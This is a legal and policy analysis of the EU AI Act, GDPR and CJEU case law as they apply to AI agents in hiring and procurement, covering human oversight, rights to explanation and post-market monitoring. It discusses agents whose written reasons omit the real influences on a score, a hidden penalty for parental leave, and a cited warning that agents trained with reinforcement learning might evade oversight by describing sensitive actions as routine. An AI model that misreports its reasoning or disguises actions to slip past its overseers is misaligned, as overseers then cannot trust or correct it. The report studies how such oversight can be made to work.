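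The case against relying on written reasoning is strongest when companies use it as proof that an agent decided for acceptable reasons, which is the use they most want to make of it. In the cue experiments, models often gave reasons that looked complete but left out the influence that had changed the answer. Influences that arrive through tools are even less likely to appear in the reasoning, and agents receive most of their information through tools. Companies also often see only a summary of the reasoning, or the short reasons on the approval screen.

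Written reasoning is therefore much more useful for detecting a problem than for ruling one out. If the hiring agent writes "the gap in 2021 suggests parental leave" before it lowers a score, the employer has good grounds to stop using the agent and investigate, even though the sentence does not prove what caused the drop. If the reasoning never mentions parental leave, the employer has learned very little and would still need the reruns to find out whether applicants who took leave receive lower scores, with enough reruns to detect a one-point difference.

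## Can the employee who approves the decision check the agent's work?

The recruiter who approves the hiring agent's list can check whether the ten proposed candidates suit the job, but cannot tell from the list whether the agent wrongly passed over any of the other 190. The agent's written reasons may also omit what really affected a score. *Article 14* on artificialintelligenceact.eu gives 2 December 2027 as the start date for Annex III systems. From then, the software company must design the agent so that people can oversee it effectively, and the employer must choose suitable people to do this and support them. Neither duty covers the supplier agent, though the purchasing manager who uses it has much the same practical problem.

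### How much the recruiter must understand

Article 13(1) requires a high-risk system to be transparent enough for deployers to interpret its output and use it appropriately. This could mean that the recruiter needs insight into how the model arrived at a score, or only enough information to judge the score and decide what to do with it.

A serious argument for the stricter reading is that a recruiter who doesn't know that parental leave lowered a score will mistake the score for a measure of ability.

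But the related rule in Article 14 requires only that overseers be able to interpret the output correctly, "taking into account, for example, the interpretation tools and methods available". This wording allows for the limits of existing methods. Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues (2025) also note in *The Impact of Human-AI Interaction on Discrimination*, a report by the European Commission's Joint Research Centre, that the Act does not mandate explainable-AI techniques. They read it as requiring that overseers be able to understand a system's inputs and outputs, even though most models are opaque. The stricter reading would also exclude every agent built on a current language model, because even the models' makers cannot fully explain an output.

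The second reading is therefore more convincing, but it still demands a lot. For application 37, the recruiter would need to see at least:

- the criteria, and the marks the agent gave for each
- the failed register search, with a warning that the register omits foreign certificates
- how much scores vary when the agent repeats a run, which in the invented test was about 3 points

The recruiter could then see that there is no real difference between 71 and 72 points, and that the missing certificate needs a phone call. The recruiter would not need to know how the model works internally to see this. But the recruiter would not see a hidden penalty for parental leave, which the software company has to look for in its own tests.

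### What the overseer must be able to do

Article 14(4) requires the system's design to give the overseer five abilities, "as appropriate and proportionate". The table lists these abilities from the European Commission's *Article 14*, with examples for the hiring agent that are not in the Article itself.

| The overseer can | For the hiring agent | Probably too little |
|---|---|---|
| Understand the system's capacities and limits, and monitor it | The recruiter knows which CV languages it scores less accurately and sees which files it could not open | A general warning that AI makes mistakes |
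| Remain aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a system's output | Training with lists that look convincing but contain errors | One sentence in the manual |
| Interpret the output correctly | The recruiter knows what a score measures and how much it varies | Ten names in order |
| Disregard, override or reverse the output | The recruiter can add application 37, remove a name or fill the vacancy without the agent | An approval button with no alternative |
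| Intervene or stop the system in a safe state | The recruiter can stop the emails and see which have gone out | A button that only closes the window |

The software company can build these measures into the agent or specify measures for the employer to carry out. Under Article 26(1), the employer must make sure it uses the agent according to the instructions. Under Article 26(2), it must assign oversight to people with "the necessary competence, training and authority, as well as the necessary support". Article 26(3) leaves the employer free to decide how to organise this.

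An employee can have formal authority that is hard to use in practice. If a junior recruiter has to justify every change to the list but can approve it without comment, the employer has made approval the easier choice. "Support" should include working time, because a competent employee still needs time to read, but the Act sets no minimum. *Human oversight of AI systems*, a legal commentary from In Principle, notes that the Act clearly calls for human oversight in its aims but is less clear about the specific duties of companies that use AI.

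A company could also satisfy a checklist without learning whether its oversight works. Buscemi and colleagues list seven checks under human agency and oversight, such as confirming that a person can take control and the system keeps an audit trail. They classify all seven as controls of documents and procedures, and none as tests. An employer could add a test by planting known errors in practice lists and counting how many its recruiters catch. If they caught 12 out of 40, their true detection rate would probably be between about 18% and 45%, and the employer would know that approval alone offers little protection.

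### The weaker duty on AI literacy

Before the July 2026 amendment, Article 4 required companies to ensure that their staff had a sufficient level of AI literacy. It now requires measures to support AI literacy, which must take account of employees' knowledge and experience, the context of use and the people on whom the company uses the system. According to the recitals, the earlier, stricter duty did not suit every company and burdened smaller ones in particular. The Commission must now publish practical examples of how to comply, and the AI Board must adopt recommendations.

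The amendment left Articles 13, 14 and 26 unchanged. From December 2027, Article 26(2) requires the person who oversees a high-risk agent to have the necessary competence, so an employer can't justify using an untrained overseer by pointing out that Article 4 guarantees no particular level of literacy. For the manufacturer's purchasing manager, only the weaker duty in Article 4 applies.

### What happened when professionals received AI advice

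The Joint Research Centre's experiment is one of the larger tests of whether human oversight prevents discrimination. Gaudeul and colleagues recruited 1,411 professionals in Italy and Germany in 2023, about half from human resources and half from banking. Each chose between two applicants 12 times.

The applicants were real people, but the jobs and loans were fictional. Earlier, 528 members of the public had added up as many short sums as they could in five minutes and decided how much of a 100-point loan they would repay from the 300 points it would earn them. The professionals earned more if they hired someone who solved many sums or lent to someone who repaid a lot.

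The researchers divided the professionals into three groups. One group of 460 received no AI advice, and 474 received grades from a system that did not use gender or nationality. The remaining 477 received grades from a system that used both and favoured men and Germans. The grades came with a plus or minus for each characteristic, so participants could see when the system had marked someone down for being a woman.

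Participants followed even the strongest recommendations only about 55% of the time, compared with the 50% expected from random choice. The table shows how well the applicants they chose performed and how well the recommended applicants would have performed.

| Who made the choice | Hiring: sums solved | Lending: points repaid |
|---|---|---|
| Professionals without AI | 59.1 | 109.1 |
| Professionals advised by the fair system | 59.9 | 107.2 |
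| The fair system alone | 61.2 | 114.9 |
| Professionals advised by the discriminatory system | 59.9 | 109.8 |
| The discriminatory system alone | 64.8 | 119.8 |

The professionals gained almost nothing from the advice, and their choices without AI were about as good as picking applicants at random. The discriminatory system was also more accurate, so participants who followed it more closely would have earned more and discriminated more. The gain from following either system may be overstated, because the researchers did not test the models on a separate set of applicants.

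*Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*, a paper by Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues on the same experiment, calls this algorithm aversion, the tendency to reject a system's advice in favour of one's own judgement. Article 14 mentions only the opposite problem, automation bias. An employer that trains recruiters only to distrust the agent might therefore make their decisions worse.

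Rejecting advice often did not protect the participants from its bias. They somewhat favoured women without AI, but this preference disappeared with the fair system. The paper reports that the discriminatory system led to a bias against women, but the detailed results in the longer report show this reversal mainly among male participants. The discriminatory system also led participants to choose fewer Italians. The fair system did not stop German participants from favouring Germans.

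The researchers had told participants whether their system was fair or discriminatory, and warned those with the discriminatory one that relying on it could lead them to discriminate. Participants followed both systems equally often and rated them as equally fair. This counts against the idea that overseers only need to "remain aware" of a risk. It also suggests that showing explanations is not enough, although the experiment had no group that received advice without explanations.

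Employers also can't rely on recruiters' own accounts of how much the AI influenced them. Participants who said they had relied on the AI were no more likely to have followed it. The 13 participants interviewed afterwards generally put their company's interests before their own view of fairness. They wanted clearer guidance on when to override a recommendation, and feedback on whether their decisions had been right. An employer can provide both. The guidance could, for example, tell recruiters to disregard any deduction for a missing foreign certificate.

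People follow biased advice more closely in some settings. HCAMag's *Human decisions in recruitment mirror AI bias* describes a University of Washington experiment in which participants chose three of five candidates to interview. Four candidates were equally qualified, and the simulated AI advice had no racial bias, moderate bias or severe bias. As the article's title indicates, participants' choices reflected the bias. The equal qualifications may explain part of the difference from the Joint Research Centre's results, since they gave participants little reason to disagree with the advice.

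Neither experiment involved an agent. The Joint Research Centre's participants predicted who would add up numbers quickly, which takes different skills from recruiting, so the results provide little evidence of how well professionals judge real candidates. Their task was easier in one respect, because they saw both applicants and all the information the system had used. The recruiter using the hiring agent sees only ten of 200 applicants, after the agent has taken several hundred steps. The researchers also removed participants who finished the hiring task in under five minutes or took more than 30, so the results exclude the most hurried reviewers.

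### How long a proper check would take

In the example run, the agent produced its list at 09:31 and the recruiter approved it at 09:40. Nine minutes is 54 seconds for each proposed candidate, or less than three seconds for each of the 200 applicants.

Suppose it takes five minutes to read an application and compare it with the agent's score, reasons and search results. A careful check of a long CV could take longer.

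| What the recruiter reads | Applications | Time |
|---|---|---|
| Everything | 200 | 16 hours 40 minutes |
| The ten proposed candidates | 10 | 50 minutes |
| Those ten and the next ten in the ranking | 20 | 1 hour 40 minutes |
| Those 20 and a random 20 of the other 180 | 40 | 3 hours 20 minutes |

Checking everything takes two working days for one vacancy, which removes most of the reason for buying the agent. Even at one minute per application, the check would take more than three hours. Reading the log's 471 steps at ten seconds each would take almost 80 minutes, and the recruiter would still need the CVs to know whether the agent had read them correctly.

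Reading the next ten applications in the ranking is probably the best use of extra time. Small errors matter most near the cut-off, and this check would have included application 37. It would not help an applicant whom the agent placed 150th because it misread eight years of experience as three.

The recruiter can find errors of that kind by checking a random sample if the errors are common. If the agent had wrongly rejected nine of the remaining 180 applicants, a sample of 20 would have about a two-in-three chance of including at least one. To raise that chance to 95%, the recruiter would have to read about 50 applications, which would take more than four hours. The recruiter also has to recognise the error, preferably by judging the application before seeing the agent's score.

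Sampling works better across many vacancies. An employer that checks 20 rejected applications for each of 30 vacancies has read 600, enough to notice if the agent often marks down people who trained abroad. Finding such a pattern helps future applicants and may justify reopening old cases, but most of the people the agent wrongly rejected will not be in the sample.

Article 14 requires oversight measures that match the system's risks, autonomy and context, but it does not expressly require anyone to read all 200 applications. An employer could reasonably argue that it is enough to check the ten shortlisted applications in full, check near misses and sample regularly. Nine minutes of review for a shortlist that excludes 190 people would be much harder to defend, especially if nobody ever looks at the rejected applications.

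### Before, during or after the action

Gaudeul and colleagues distinguish a human "in the loop", who takes part in each decision, from one "on the loop", who watches a system and stops it if necessary. People can also review decisions afterwards, for instance when someone complains. Agents need a combination of these forms of oversight because some of their steps are harder to undo than others.

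Approval beforehand gives the most protection if it comes early enough. The recruiter approves the hiring agent's list before the emails go out, but by then the agent has already sent an applicant's name to the welding register, at 09:06, and nobody can withdraw that disclosure. If the employer wants a person to decide who may receive applicants' data, the recruiter must approve the list of outside services before the run starts.

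It makes more sense to require approval only for steps that disclose data, contact people, spend money or delete records than to require it for every step. If every step needed approval, the recruiter would face several hundred requests, most of them as trivial as opening a file, and would soon start approving them without reading them.

The software around the model should enforce these approvals. Nannini and colleagues warn that reinforcement learning could lead an agent to evade oversight. An agent rewarded for finishing quickly might learn to describe a sensitive action as routine. If the software locks the email tool until an employee approves, the agent can't send the email however it describes the action.

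Agents work so fast that they are hard to monitor live. The hiring agent took 460 steps in 29 minutes, or about one every four seconds, so a recruiter watching the screen could not check each one. The software can instead pause the run when something specific happens, such as a file that will not open or a search that returns two people with the same name.

Stopping an agent also requires more care than stopping a calculation. If the recruiter presses stop after the agent has sent four of ten invitation emails, the agent can leave the process in a safe state only if it records which emails it sent, cancels the rest and does not resend the first four when it restarts.

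Review afterwards works for finding patterns and correcting decisions that are still open. The employer can invite a wrongly rejected applicant the next day, but a month later someone else may have the job. Similarly, the manufacturer can correct the supplier agent's draft recommendation at any time, but an award letter the agent has already sent may create legal obligations or reveal the manufacturer's price to a competing bidder.

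### Whether the recruiter ends up taking the blame

Melanie Fink, a professor of European law at Leiden University, argues that oversight can make civil servants formally accountable for AI-assisted decisions that they lack the understanding or time to influence, which she describes as setting the human up for failure (Leiden University, *Human in the loop*, 2026). She also says that people are not very good at double-checking the accuracy of a system's output, and that a human should not be the only safeguard against a disaster.

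Fink writes about public authorities, but her argument also fits the recruiter well. If a rejected applicant complains, the log shows that a named employee approved the list at 09:40. Blaming that employee is much easier than finding out which of 460 steps went wrong, or why the employer allowed so little time.

The AI Act puts the duties on companies, not on the recruiter. An employer that assigns oversight to someone without competence, authority or support breaches Article 26(2) itself. These conditions resemble the three markers Fink uses to assess effective oversight: the person's authority, their comprehension of the system and their work environment. Placing the duties on companies gives the recruiter limited protection, however, because the Act does not prevent an employer from disciplining an employee for a bad approval.

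*On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* (2024) ties effective oversight closely to moral responsibility. Its conditions for effectiveness include access to the relevant facts, self-control and fitting intentions. The conditions other than fitting intentions are together enough to make a person morally responsible. An employer that gives its recruiters what they need to oversee the agent therefore also makes it fairer to hold them responsible. But a recruiter who sees only ten names lacks access to the facts about the other applicants, so this account offers no basis for blaming them for a mistake in application 37.

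Others defend human involvement because people contribute something that systems lack. The German research institute HIIG found in a case study of lending that human judgement is indispensable, particularly in ambiguous cases. *The Human Oversight Fallacy* also considers oversight a necessary safeguard, though it criticises current assumptions about human judgement and access to knowledge. Fink would also keep people involved, but give them tasks they can do well, such as listening to the person affected. For the hiring agent, that could mean a recruiter who takes calls from rejected applicants and has the power to put them back on the list.

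Fink's objection is strongest when the recruiter could not have seen the error. It is fair to hold a recruiter responsible for inviting a welder whose CV, open on the approval screen, plainly lacks the required qualification, but not to treat the same click as confirmation that the agent judged 190 other people correctly. An employer can make this distinction clear by recording exactly what each approval covers, for example "I have read these ten applications and no others", and naming a manager who is responsible for checking the other applications.

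## What explanation is owed to a person affected by the decision?

The person behind application 37 missed the shortlist by one point and wants to know why. From 2 December 2027, Article 86 of the AI Act should entitle this applicant to an explanation from the employer. Until then, the applicant depends on the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which guarantees an explanation only for decisions based solely on automated processing. The employer will reply that the decision was not solely automated because a recruiter approved the list. Two judgments of the Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU), both about credit scores, weaken that argument.

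### What Article 86 requires

The European Commission's *Article 86* contains the current wording. The right has four conditions, and the rejected applicant probably meets them all.

- The deployer has taken a decision. The employer decided whom to interview, and so also whom not to.
- The decision was taken on the basis of the output of a high-risk system listed in Annex III. The output need not be the only basis, so the recruiter's approval does not remove the right. Systems for critical infrastructure, such as power grids, are excluded.
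- The decision has legal effects or affects the person similarly significantly. Losing the chance of a job should be enough.
- The person considers that this harms their health, safety or fundamental rights. An applicant who suspects that parental leave counted against them can point to the right not to suffer discrimination, and does not have to prove it first.

The employer must then give "clear and meaningful explanations" of the agent's role in the procedure and the main elements of the decision. The software company has no duty to the applicant under Article 86, although the employer will often need its help. The Article sets no deadline or form for the explanation, and it gives the applicant no right to have the decision reviewed or changed.

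It is debatable how much detail the "main elements" require. An employer could write that the agent ranked 200 applications, that a recruiter approved the first ten, and that this applicant was not among them. That describes the agent's role but does not explain why the applicant was not selected. Under Recital 171 of the Act, an explanation should give people a basis for exercising their rights, and the European consumer organisation BEUC takes the same position in *Consumers right to explanation under AI decision making* (2026). The employer should therefore at least tell the applicant the criteria, the score and any factors known to have weighed heavily. The Article does not clearly require an account of how the language model arrived at the score, which nobody could give in full.

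Union law, or national law that complies with it, can restrict the right to an explanation. Article 86 applies only to the extent that other Union law does not already provide the same right. It covers only high-risk systems, so an applicant cannot use it to ask about the exempt CV converter.

### Whether applicants can use Article 86 before December 2027

*Art. 113 AI Act Entry into force and application* on ai-act-law.eu shows that the amendment postponed the rules that make a system high-risk but did not postpone Article 86. An applicant could argue that the right already applies, because Article 86 refers to systems "listed in Annex III" and that list is public.

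But the Article requires a *high-risk* system that is listed there, and arguably no hiring agent has that legal status until 2 December 2027.

The European Union's exemption for older systems is a second obstacle for an applicant seeking an explanation, because every hiring agent in use today is such a system. Even on the Commission's narrow reading, the exemption seems to extend to the right to an explanation in Article 86, since that right exists only for high-risk systems.

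The European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act* is consistent with this result but does not prove it. It lists the rules authorities have enforced since August 2026, those on general-purpose models, prohibited practices, transparency and AI literacy, and does not mention Article 86. Commentary from before the amendment, such as Stanciu (2025) in *Zwischen Innovation und Verantwortung*, gives August 2026 as the start of the right. That date was correct while Article 6 was due to apply on the same day.

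Article 86 probably cannot be relied on against a private employer before December 2027, though no court appears to have decided the point. Even after that date, the exemption may leave applicants without a right under Article 86 if the employer keeps using an agent from 2026 whose design has not changed significantly.

### The rights in data protection law

The GDPR has applied since 2018, whether or not a system falls under Annex III. It places the duties on the controller, the organisation that decides why and how to process personal data. For the hiring agent, this is normally the employer, even if the agent runs on the software company's servers.

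Article 22(1) of the GDPR protects people from decisions based solely on automated processing, including profiling, that have legal or similarly significant effects on them. Such a decision is lawful only if it is necessary for a contract with the person, authorised by a law that contains safeguards, or based on the person's explicit consent. In the contract and consent cases, the person can at least demand human intervention, express their point of view and contest the decision.

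Under Article 15(1)(h) of the GDPR, anyone can ask a controller whether it uses automated decision-making covered by Article 22 and, if so, obtain "meaningful information about the logic involved", as well as the significance and likely consequences of the processing. The GDPR grants this "at least in those cases", so one can argue that the right extends to other cases, but a person can count on it only where Article 22 applies.

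One part of Article 15 applies whether or not the decision was automated. It lets the applicant ask for access to their own personal data, which includes the score of 71, the marks for each criterion and the agent's remarks about the applicant. The employer would have to remove other candidates' names. This request is the best first step for an applicant who wants to know what the agent recorded, because the employer cannot answer it by saying that the recruiter made the decision.

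Article 86 will therefore apply even where a person has genuinely weighed the agent's output, while the full GDPR right applies only where no one has. AlgoSoc, a Dutch research programme, published an opinion piece arguing that Article 86 may have limited practical impact because the GDPR right overshadows it. That view underrates Article 86 for business agents, because most of them leave the last step to an employee.

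### SCHUFA: when a score is already a decision

The CJEU's *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023) is usually called SCHUFA, after the German credit agency involved. A lender had refused a loan to a woman, known as OQ, after receiving negative information about her from SCHUFA. She asked SCHUFA for the data it held on her. It told her the score and outlined its method, but withheld the individual factors and their weights as a trade secret. It added that its customers, not SCHUFA, made the decisions.

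The data protection authority of Hesse declined to act, and OQ went to the administrative court in Wiesbaden. That court asked the CJEU whether producing the score could itself be an automated decision when the lender "draws strongly" on it.

The CJEU examined three conditions. It read "decision" broadly enough to include the result of calculating someone's ability to pay. Producing the score was automated profiling. The score significantly affected OQ because, according to the German court's findings, banks refused a loan in almost all cases where the score was insufficient. When a score plays such a determining role, creating it is itself a decision under Article 22.

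The Court was also concerned that, if the score were only a preparatory act, OQ would have a right to an explanation but no way to enforce it. The credit agency would owe no explanation because it had decided nothing, and the bank could not give one because it generally does not know how the agency calculated the score. The Court added that Article 22 is a prohibition in principle, so a company can infringe it even if nobody complains.

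### Is the hiring agent's shortlist the decision?

Felz, Nauwelaerts and Portnoy (2024) reported in *Major EU AI Banking Ruling Will Reverberate Across Sectors* that European regulators had already indicated that SCHUFA might apply to other industries. The Court does not seem to have ruled on a recruitment shortlist yet, so whether SCHUFA covers one has to be inferred from the Court's reasoning.

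Suppose the employer has used the hiring agent for 30 vacancies. The agent proposed 300 people, and recruiters replaced six of them. The recruiters opened only applications that were on the agent's lists.

The case for treating the shortlist as the decision is strong on these facts. The outcome followed the agent's proposal for 98% of the places, which is close to "almost all cases". The agent produced each list automatically, and in SCHUFA the Court looked at how the score was produced, not at what the bank's staff did with it afterwards. If the recruiter's click were the only decision, one employee who reads nothing could remove the protection of Article 22 from thousands of applicants. Recital 71 of the GDPR gives e-recruiting without human intervention as an example of what the Article covers, and no human intervened at all for the applicants outside the ten.

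The employer has some good replies. SCHUFA involved three parties, and the Court linked its concern about a gap to that situation. Here the employer is the controller, chose the agent and can obtain the information, so the applicant does not have to go back and forth between two companies. The recruiter can also add application 37, whereas OQ's lender could not correct SCHUFA's calculation. "Usually accepts" is a looser description than the German court's finding. In the Joint Research Centre's experiment, professionals followed even the strongest recommendations only about 55% of the time, so a court should not assume heavy reliance without figures.

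The ten invited candidates go on to interviews, where people decide about them. The list ends the procedure for the other 190, and nobody else at this employer considers them, so their exclusion is hard to describe as anything but the agent's decision. The same agent would only be advising at an employer whose recruiters replace 60 of 300 names and regularly read the applications that narrowly missed the list. This test depends on what recruiters do, unlike the AI Act's classification, which is based on the type of output. The employer's logs would be the main evidence.

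If the shortlist is the decision, the employer must explain it and also justify it under one of the three grounds in Article 22(2) of the GDPR. Consent is doubtful when applicants might lose their chance at the job by refusing. Necessity for a contract is more promising, and guidelines from the European data protection authorities accept it for an employer with tens of thousands of applications. Necessity is harder to show for 200 applications, which two people could read in little more than a day. A court that is reluctant to declare ordinary shortlisting tools unlawful may therefore hesitate to extend SCHUFA to shortlists.

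A pending reform could help the employer. In November 2025 the Commission proposed rewording Article 22 so that an automated decision can be necessary for a contract even if a person could have taken it. That proposal is separate from the AI Act amendment of July 2026. According to usd's *Digital Omnibus on AI*, the remaining parts of the package are still in the legislative process, and agreement is expected in the first half of 2027. The wording may change before then, and the current Article 22 applies in the meantime.

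### Dun & Bradstreet Austria: what the explanation must contain

The second judgment, the CJEU's *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), arose after a mobile phone operator refused a customer a contract for €10 a month. An automated assessment by the credit agency Dun & Bradstreet had found her credit standing insufficient. *Credit reference agencies, consumer profiling and the GDPR* (2025) reports that her credit score was in fact good. An Austrian court found that the agency had neither given her meaningful information about the logic involved nor sufficiently explained why it could not. When she tried to enforce that ruling, another court asked the CJEU what the agency had to tell her.

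According to the CJEU's press release *Automated credit assessment* (2025), the controller must describe the procedure and principles "actually applied" so that the person can understand which of their personal data it used and how. The Court derived this duty from the purpose of the right to an explanation, since people cannot contest a decision they do not understand.

An explanation must be concise and intelligible. *Credit reference agencies, consumer profiling and the GDPR* reports that neither the algorithm itself nor a detailed description of every step meets this standard. An employer therefore cannot adequately explain the decision to the applicant by sending all 471 steps of the agent's log.

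The CJEU said that it "could in particular be appropriate" to tell the person how far different personal data would have led to a different result. This is a recommendation, although the blog post presents it as a required part of every explanation. The method suits agents well because a company can change a fact and run the agent again. A credit formula will give one definite answer, but the hiring agent's result can vary between runs, so the employer has to say how often the result would have changed.

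"Actually applied" is the hardest requirement to meet. A general brochure about the agent does not meet it, and neither does a persuasive reason that the model wrote afterwards, if the employer has no evidence that the reason affected the score. The judgment does not address systems whose makers cannot fully explain them. The safest course is to state what the records and tests establish and what they leave unknown.

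### When the company invokes trade secrets

Under the Dun & Bradstreet judgment, the employer may not refuse an explanation merely because the software company regards its scoring prompt as a trade secret. A controller that believes the information contains trade secrets or other people's protected data must give it to the data protection authority or the court, which weighs the interests and decides how much the applicant may see. The CJEU also ruled out national laws that exclude access as a rule whenever a trade secret is at stake.

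The applicant may thus never see the full prompt, but someone independent will. Most requests can be answered without this dispute, because an explanation can name the criteria and their effect without reproducing the prompt. However, the employer cannot hand over a prompt it has never received, and the instructions for use required by the AI Act need not contain it. The employer's contract with the software company should therefore oblige the company to supply the prompt to an authority or court on request.

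### Borrowers and platform workers

Two newer directives include a right to an explanation even when a decision is not fully automated. Directives bind companies through national law, so the details can differ between countries.

| Right | Who has it | What triggers it | What the person can obtain | From |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Act, Article 86 | Affected persons | A decision based on the output of an Annex III high-risk system | The system's role and the main elements of the decision | 2 December 2027, on the better view |
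| GDPR, Articles 15(1)(h) and 22 | People whose data a controller processes | A significant decision based solely on automated processing | The procedure and principles actually applied; usually also human intervention | Already applies |
| Consumer Credit Directive (2023/2225), Article 18 | Consumers who apply for credit | A creditworthiness assessment that involves automated processing of personal data | An explanation of the assessment, including its logic and risks; a review by a person | 20 November 2026 |
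| Platform Work Directive (2024/2831), Article 11 | People who work through digital labour platforms | A decision that an automated system takes or supports | An explanation; written reasons for serious measures such as closing an account; a review | National law due by 2 December 2026 |

Under the Consumer Credit Directive, a consumer whose bank uses a loan agent can get an explanation from the bank if the credit assessment involved automated processing. The consumer no longer has to argue that the agent's output counts as an automated decision under the SCHUFA judgment. Under the Platform Work Directive, a ride-hailing driver whose account was closed on an agent's recommendation can ask the platform for reasons, even if a manager confirmed the closure. Neither directive covers an ordinary employer that uses a hiring agent.

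Under Article 86(3), Article 86 applies only "to the extent" that Union law does not already provide the right to an explanation. The borrower would use the credit directive for the assessment, and Article 86 could still cover anything the directive leaves out. This wording causes difficulty when a country is late in adopting its national law, because the directive provides the right but a consumer generally cannot enforce a directive directly against a private bank. Article 86 should remain available in that case, since otherwise the borrower could enforce neither right.

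### A sample explanation

Suppose the applicant asks for an explanation in early 2028, and the employer has the full trace and the software company's reruns. The left column contains a letter the employer could send, with the support for each statement in the right column.

| Statement to the applicant | Can the records support it? |
|---|---|
| "An AI agent scored all 200 applications and proposed ten people for interview." | Yes, the log shows this |
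| "A recruiter approved those ten and did not open your application." | Only if the log records which files the recruiter opened |
| "The agent read your CV and searched for your certificate in a welding register." | Yes, though reading a fact does not prove that it counted |
| "You received 71 points out of 100. The lowest score on the list was 72." | Yes |
| "Your score fell from 78 to 71 after the register returned no entry." | Yes for the order of events, no for the cause |
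| "In 40 repeat runs you reached the shortlist 18 times. Without the failed search, it was 34 times out of 40." | Yes, from the test report; the log alone cannot show it |
| "A missing entry should not lower a score, because the register omits foreign certificates." | Yes, from the provider's documentation |
| "You can send us your certificate, and a recruiter will read your application." | This is a promise, which the employer has to keep |

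The letter fits on half a page and would meet much of what both Article 86 and the Dun & Bradstreet judgment require. It should also list the scoring criteria and the applicant's marks for each.

The explanation deliberately omits two sentences that employers like to write. "We selected the most suitable candidates" cannot be proved from the scores, which vary by about 3 points between runs. "Your parental leave played no part" would be worse, because the reruns could not rule out a two-point penalty. If the applicant asks about the leave, the employer can say that its test found no clear effect but was too small to exclude one.

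Some employers will hesitate to admit a probable fault in such a letter. Austria's social ministry notes in the *Enlightenment 4.0 Business manual* (2025) that an explanation often enables people to claim compensation or take legal action. This gives employers a reason to find the fault before an applicant asks, but it does not justify a vaguer answer.

### Why a losing supplier usually has no such right

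A company that loses the parts contract can rely on none of these rights. The GDPR protects natural persons, and its definition of profiling covers only them. Article 86 does not apply because the supplier agent is not a high-risk system. The two directives protect consumers and platform workers.

The toolmaker who works alone is better placed because he is a natural person. He can ask the manufacturer for the personal data its agent collected about him, including the two former clients' opinions. If the agent marked him down as unreliable and the purchasing manager nearly always follows its ranking, he could also invoke SCHUFA, provided losing the contract affects him significantly. A larger bidder's engineers can also request data about themselves if the bid contained their CVs, but their employer will not learn from this why it lost.

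Other law may entitle a company to an explanation. A public authority that awards a contract under EU procurement rules must give unsuccessful bidders reasons on request, whether or not it used an agent. A private manufacturer normally has no comparable duty, so a supplier that wants reasons should ask, before it bids, for the tender terms to include a right to them.

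## How are agents monitored after release, and who enforces the duties?

The tests in the hiring agent's technical documentation show how it behaved before the sale. It may behave differently later if the software company rewrites the prompt, the model's maker replaces the model, or the agent collects notes from earlier runs. Once the high-risk rules apply in December 2027, the software company and the employer must both look for such changes. The software company must also report serious incidents to an authority, usually within 15 days.

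A national authority will enforce these duties for the hiring agent. If the maker of the language model also sold the agent, the Commission's AI Office would supervise the provider. The supplier agent is not high-risk, so the Act does not require the manufacturer to monitor it.

### What the provider and the employer must monitor

The amended text in the European Commission's *Article 72* requires the provider of a high-risk system to "actively and systematically" collect and analyse data on the system's performance throughout its lifetime. The provider must use this data to check whether the system still meets the technical requirements, so a software company that only answers complaints does too little. Where relevant, the provider must also analyse how its agent interacts with other AI systems, such as a second agent that checks certificates.

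The provider describes its methods in a monitoring plan, which is part of the technical documentation. The original Act required the Commission to prescribe a template for this plan. The template will now be voluntary. The reason given in the European Union's recitals is that monitoring needs to fit each provider's organisation. For the hiring agent, the plan might cover a weekly test on a fixed set of applications, the share of register searches that fail, and how often recruiters change the proposed list.

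Article 26(5) requires the employer to monitor the agent "on the basis of the instructions for use", so the quality of the monitoring depends on how good those instructions are. For example, "tell us if more than one register search in ten fails" gives a recruiter something to measure, but "check the results regularly" does not. Banks and other regulated financial institutions meet the monitoring duty by following the governance rules of financial services law.

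The table shows what the companies must tell each other and the authority.

| From | To | Information | When |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software company | Employer | How to monitor the agent and read its logs; planned changes | In the instructions for use |
| Employer | Software company | Data on how the agent performs | "Where relevant" |
| Employer | Software company or distributor, and the authority | Reasons to believe that the agent may present a risk even when used as instructed | Without undue delay; the employer must also stop using the agent |
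| Employer | Software company first, then any importer or distributor and the authority | A serious incident | Immediately |
| Software company | Authority | A report on the serious incident | Usually within 15 days |
| Model's maker | Software company | New versions and known faults | As their written agreement provides |

The words "where relevant" leave the employer some freedom not to share performance data. A software company that wants regular figures should require them in its contracts, because a single employer may see too few cases to notice a problem. An employer that receives five applications a year from welders who trained abroad is unlikely to notice that the agent scores them three points too low, but a software company with 40 such customers can compare 200 applications. Counts and average scores are usually enough for this, so the employer doesn't need to send any CVs.

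An employer that has to stop using the agent also needs another way to fill its vacancies. It should keep enough trained recruiters to read applications themselves for a few weeks.

### Reporting serious incidents

Article 3(49) defines a serious incident as one that leads to death or serious harm to health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, a breach of EU obligations that protect fundamental rights, or serious harm to property or the environment. The European Commission's draft guidance on incident reports, *Bozza di linee guida Commissione UE 23 settembre 2025* (2025), repeats the Act's wording that an incident may lead to such a result "directly or indirectly". Discrimination by the hiring agent can therefore be a serious incident even if the recruiter approved the decision.

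The European Commission's *Article 73* requires the software company to report an incident as soon as it has established that its agent caused it, or that this is reasonably likely. The company has at most 15 days after becoming aware of the incident, ten if someone has died, and two if the incident involves critical infrastructure or a "widespread infringement". That term can cover the same unlawful practice in at least three member states, so a company whose agent discriminates against applicants in Germany, France and Italy may have only two days.

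Discrimination usually shows up as a pattern in many scores, which makes it hard to say when the company became aware of it. The Act does not specify when this happens. The company could decide in advance that it will consider itself aware once a second test confirms the first. If it needs more time to investigate, it may send an incomplete report and complete it later.

Until it has informed the authority, the company must not investigate in a way that alters the agent and could hide the cause. It should therefore save the prompt, model version, tool settings and memory before repairing anything, and run any tests on a copy. The authority must take appropriate measures within seven days of receiving the report. If the incident concerns fundamental rights, the authority must also inform the public bodies that protect those rights, such as equality bodies.

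### When a change requires a new assessment

Article 3(23) defines a substantial modification as an unforeseen change that affects a system's compliance or intended purpose. According to the European Commission's *Article 43*, the modified system needs a new conformity assessment, even if only the current customer continues to use it. The provider of a recruitment agent carries out this assessment itself, so most of the work is repeating the tests and updating the documentation.

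Recital 128 is stricter than the Article because it covers any change that "may affect" compliance, such as a new software architecture. The Article's wording prevails, but the difference is small in practice because a provider often cannot know whether a change has affected compliance until it tests the changed agent.

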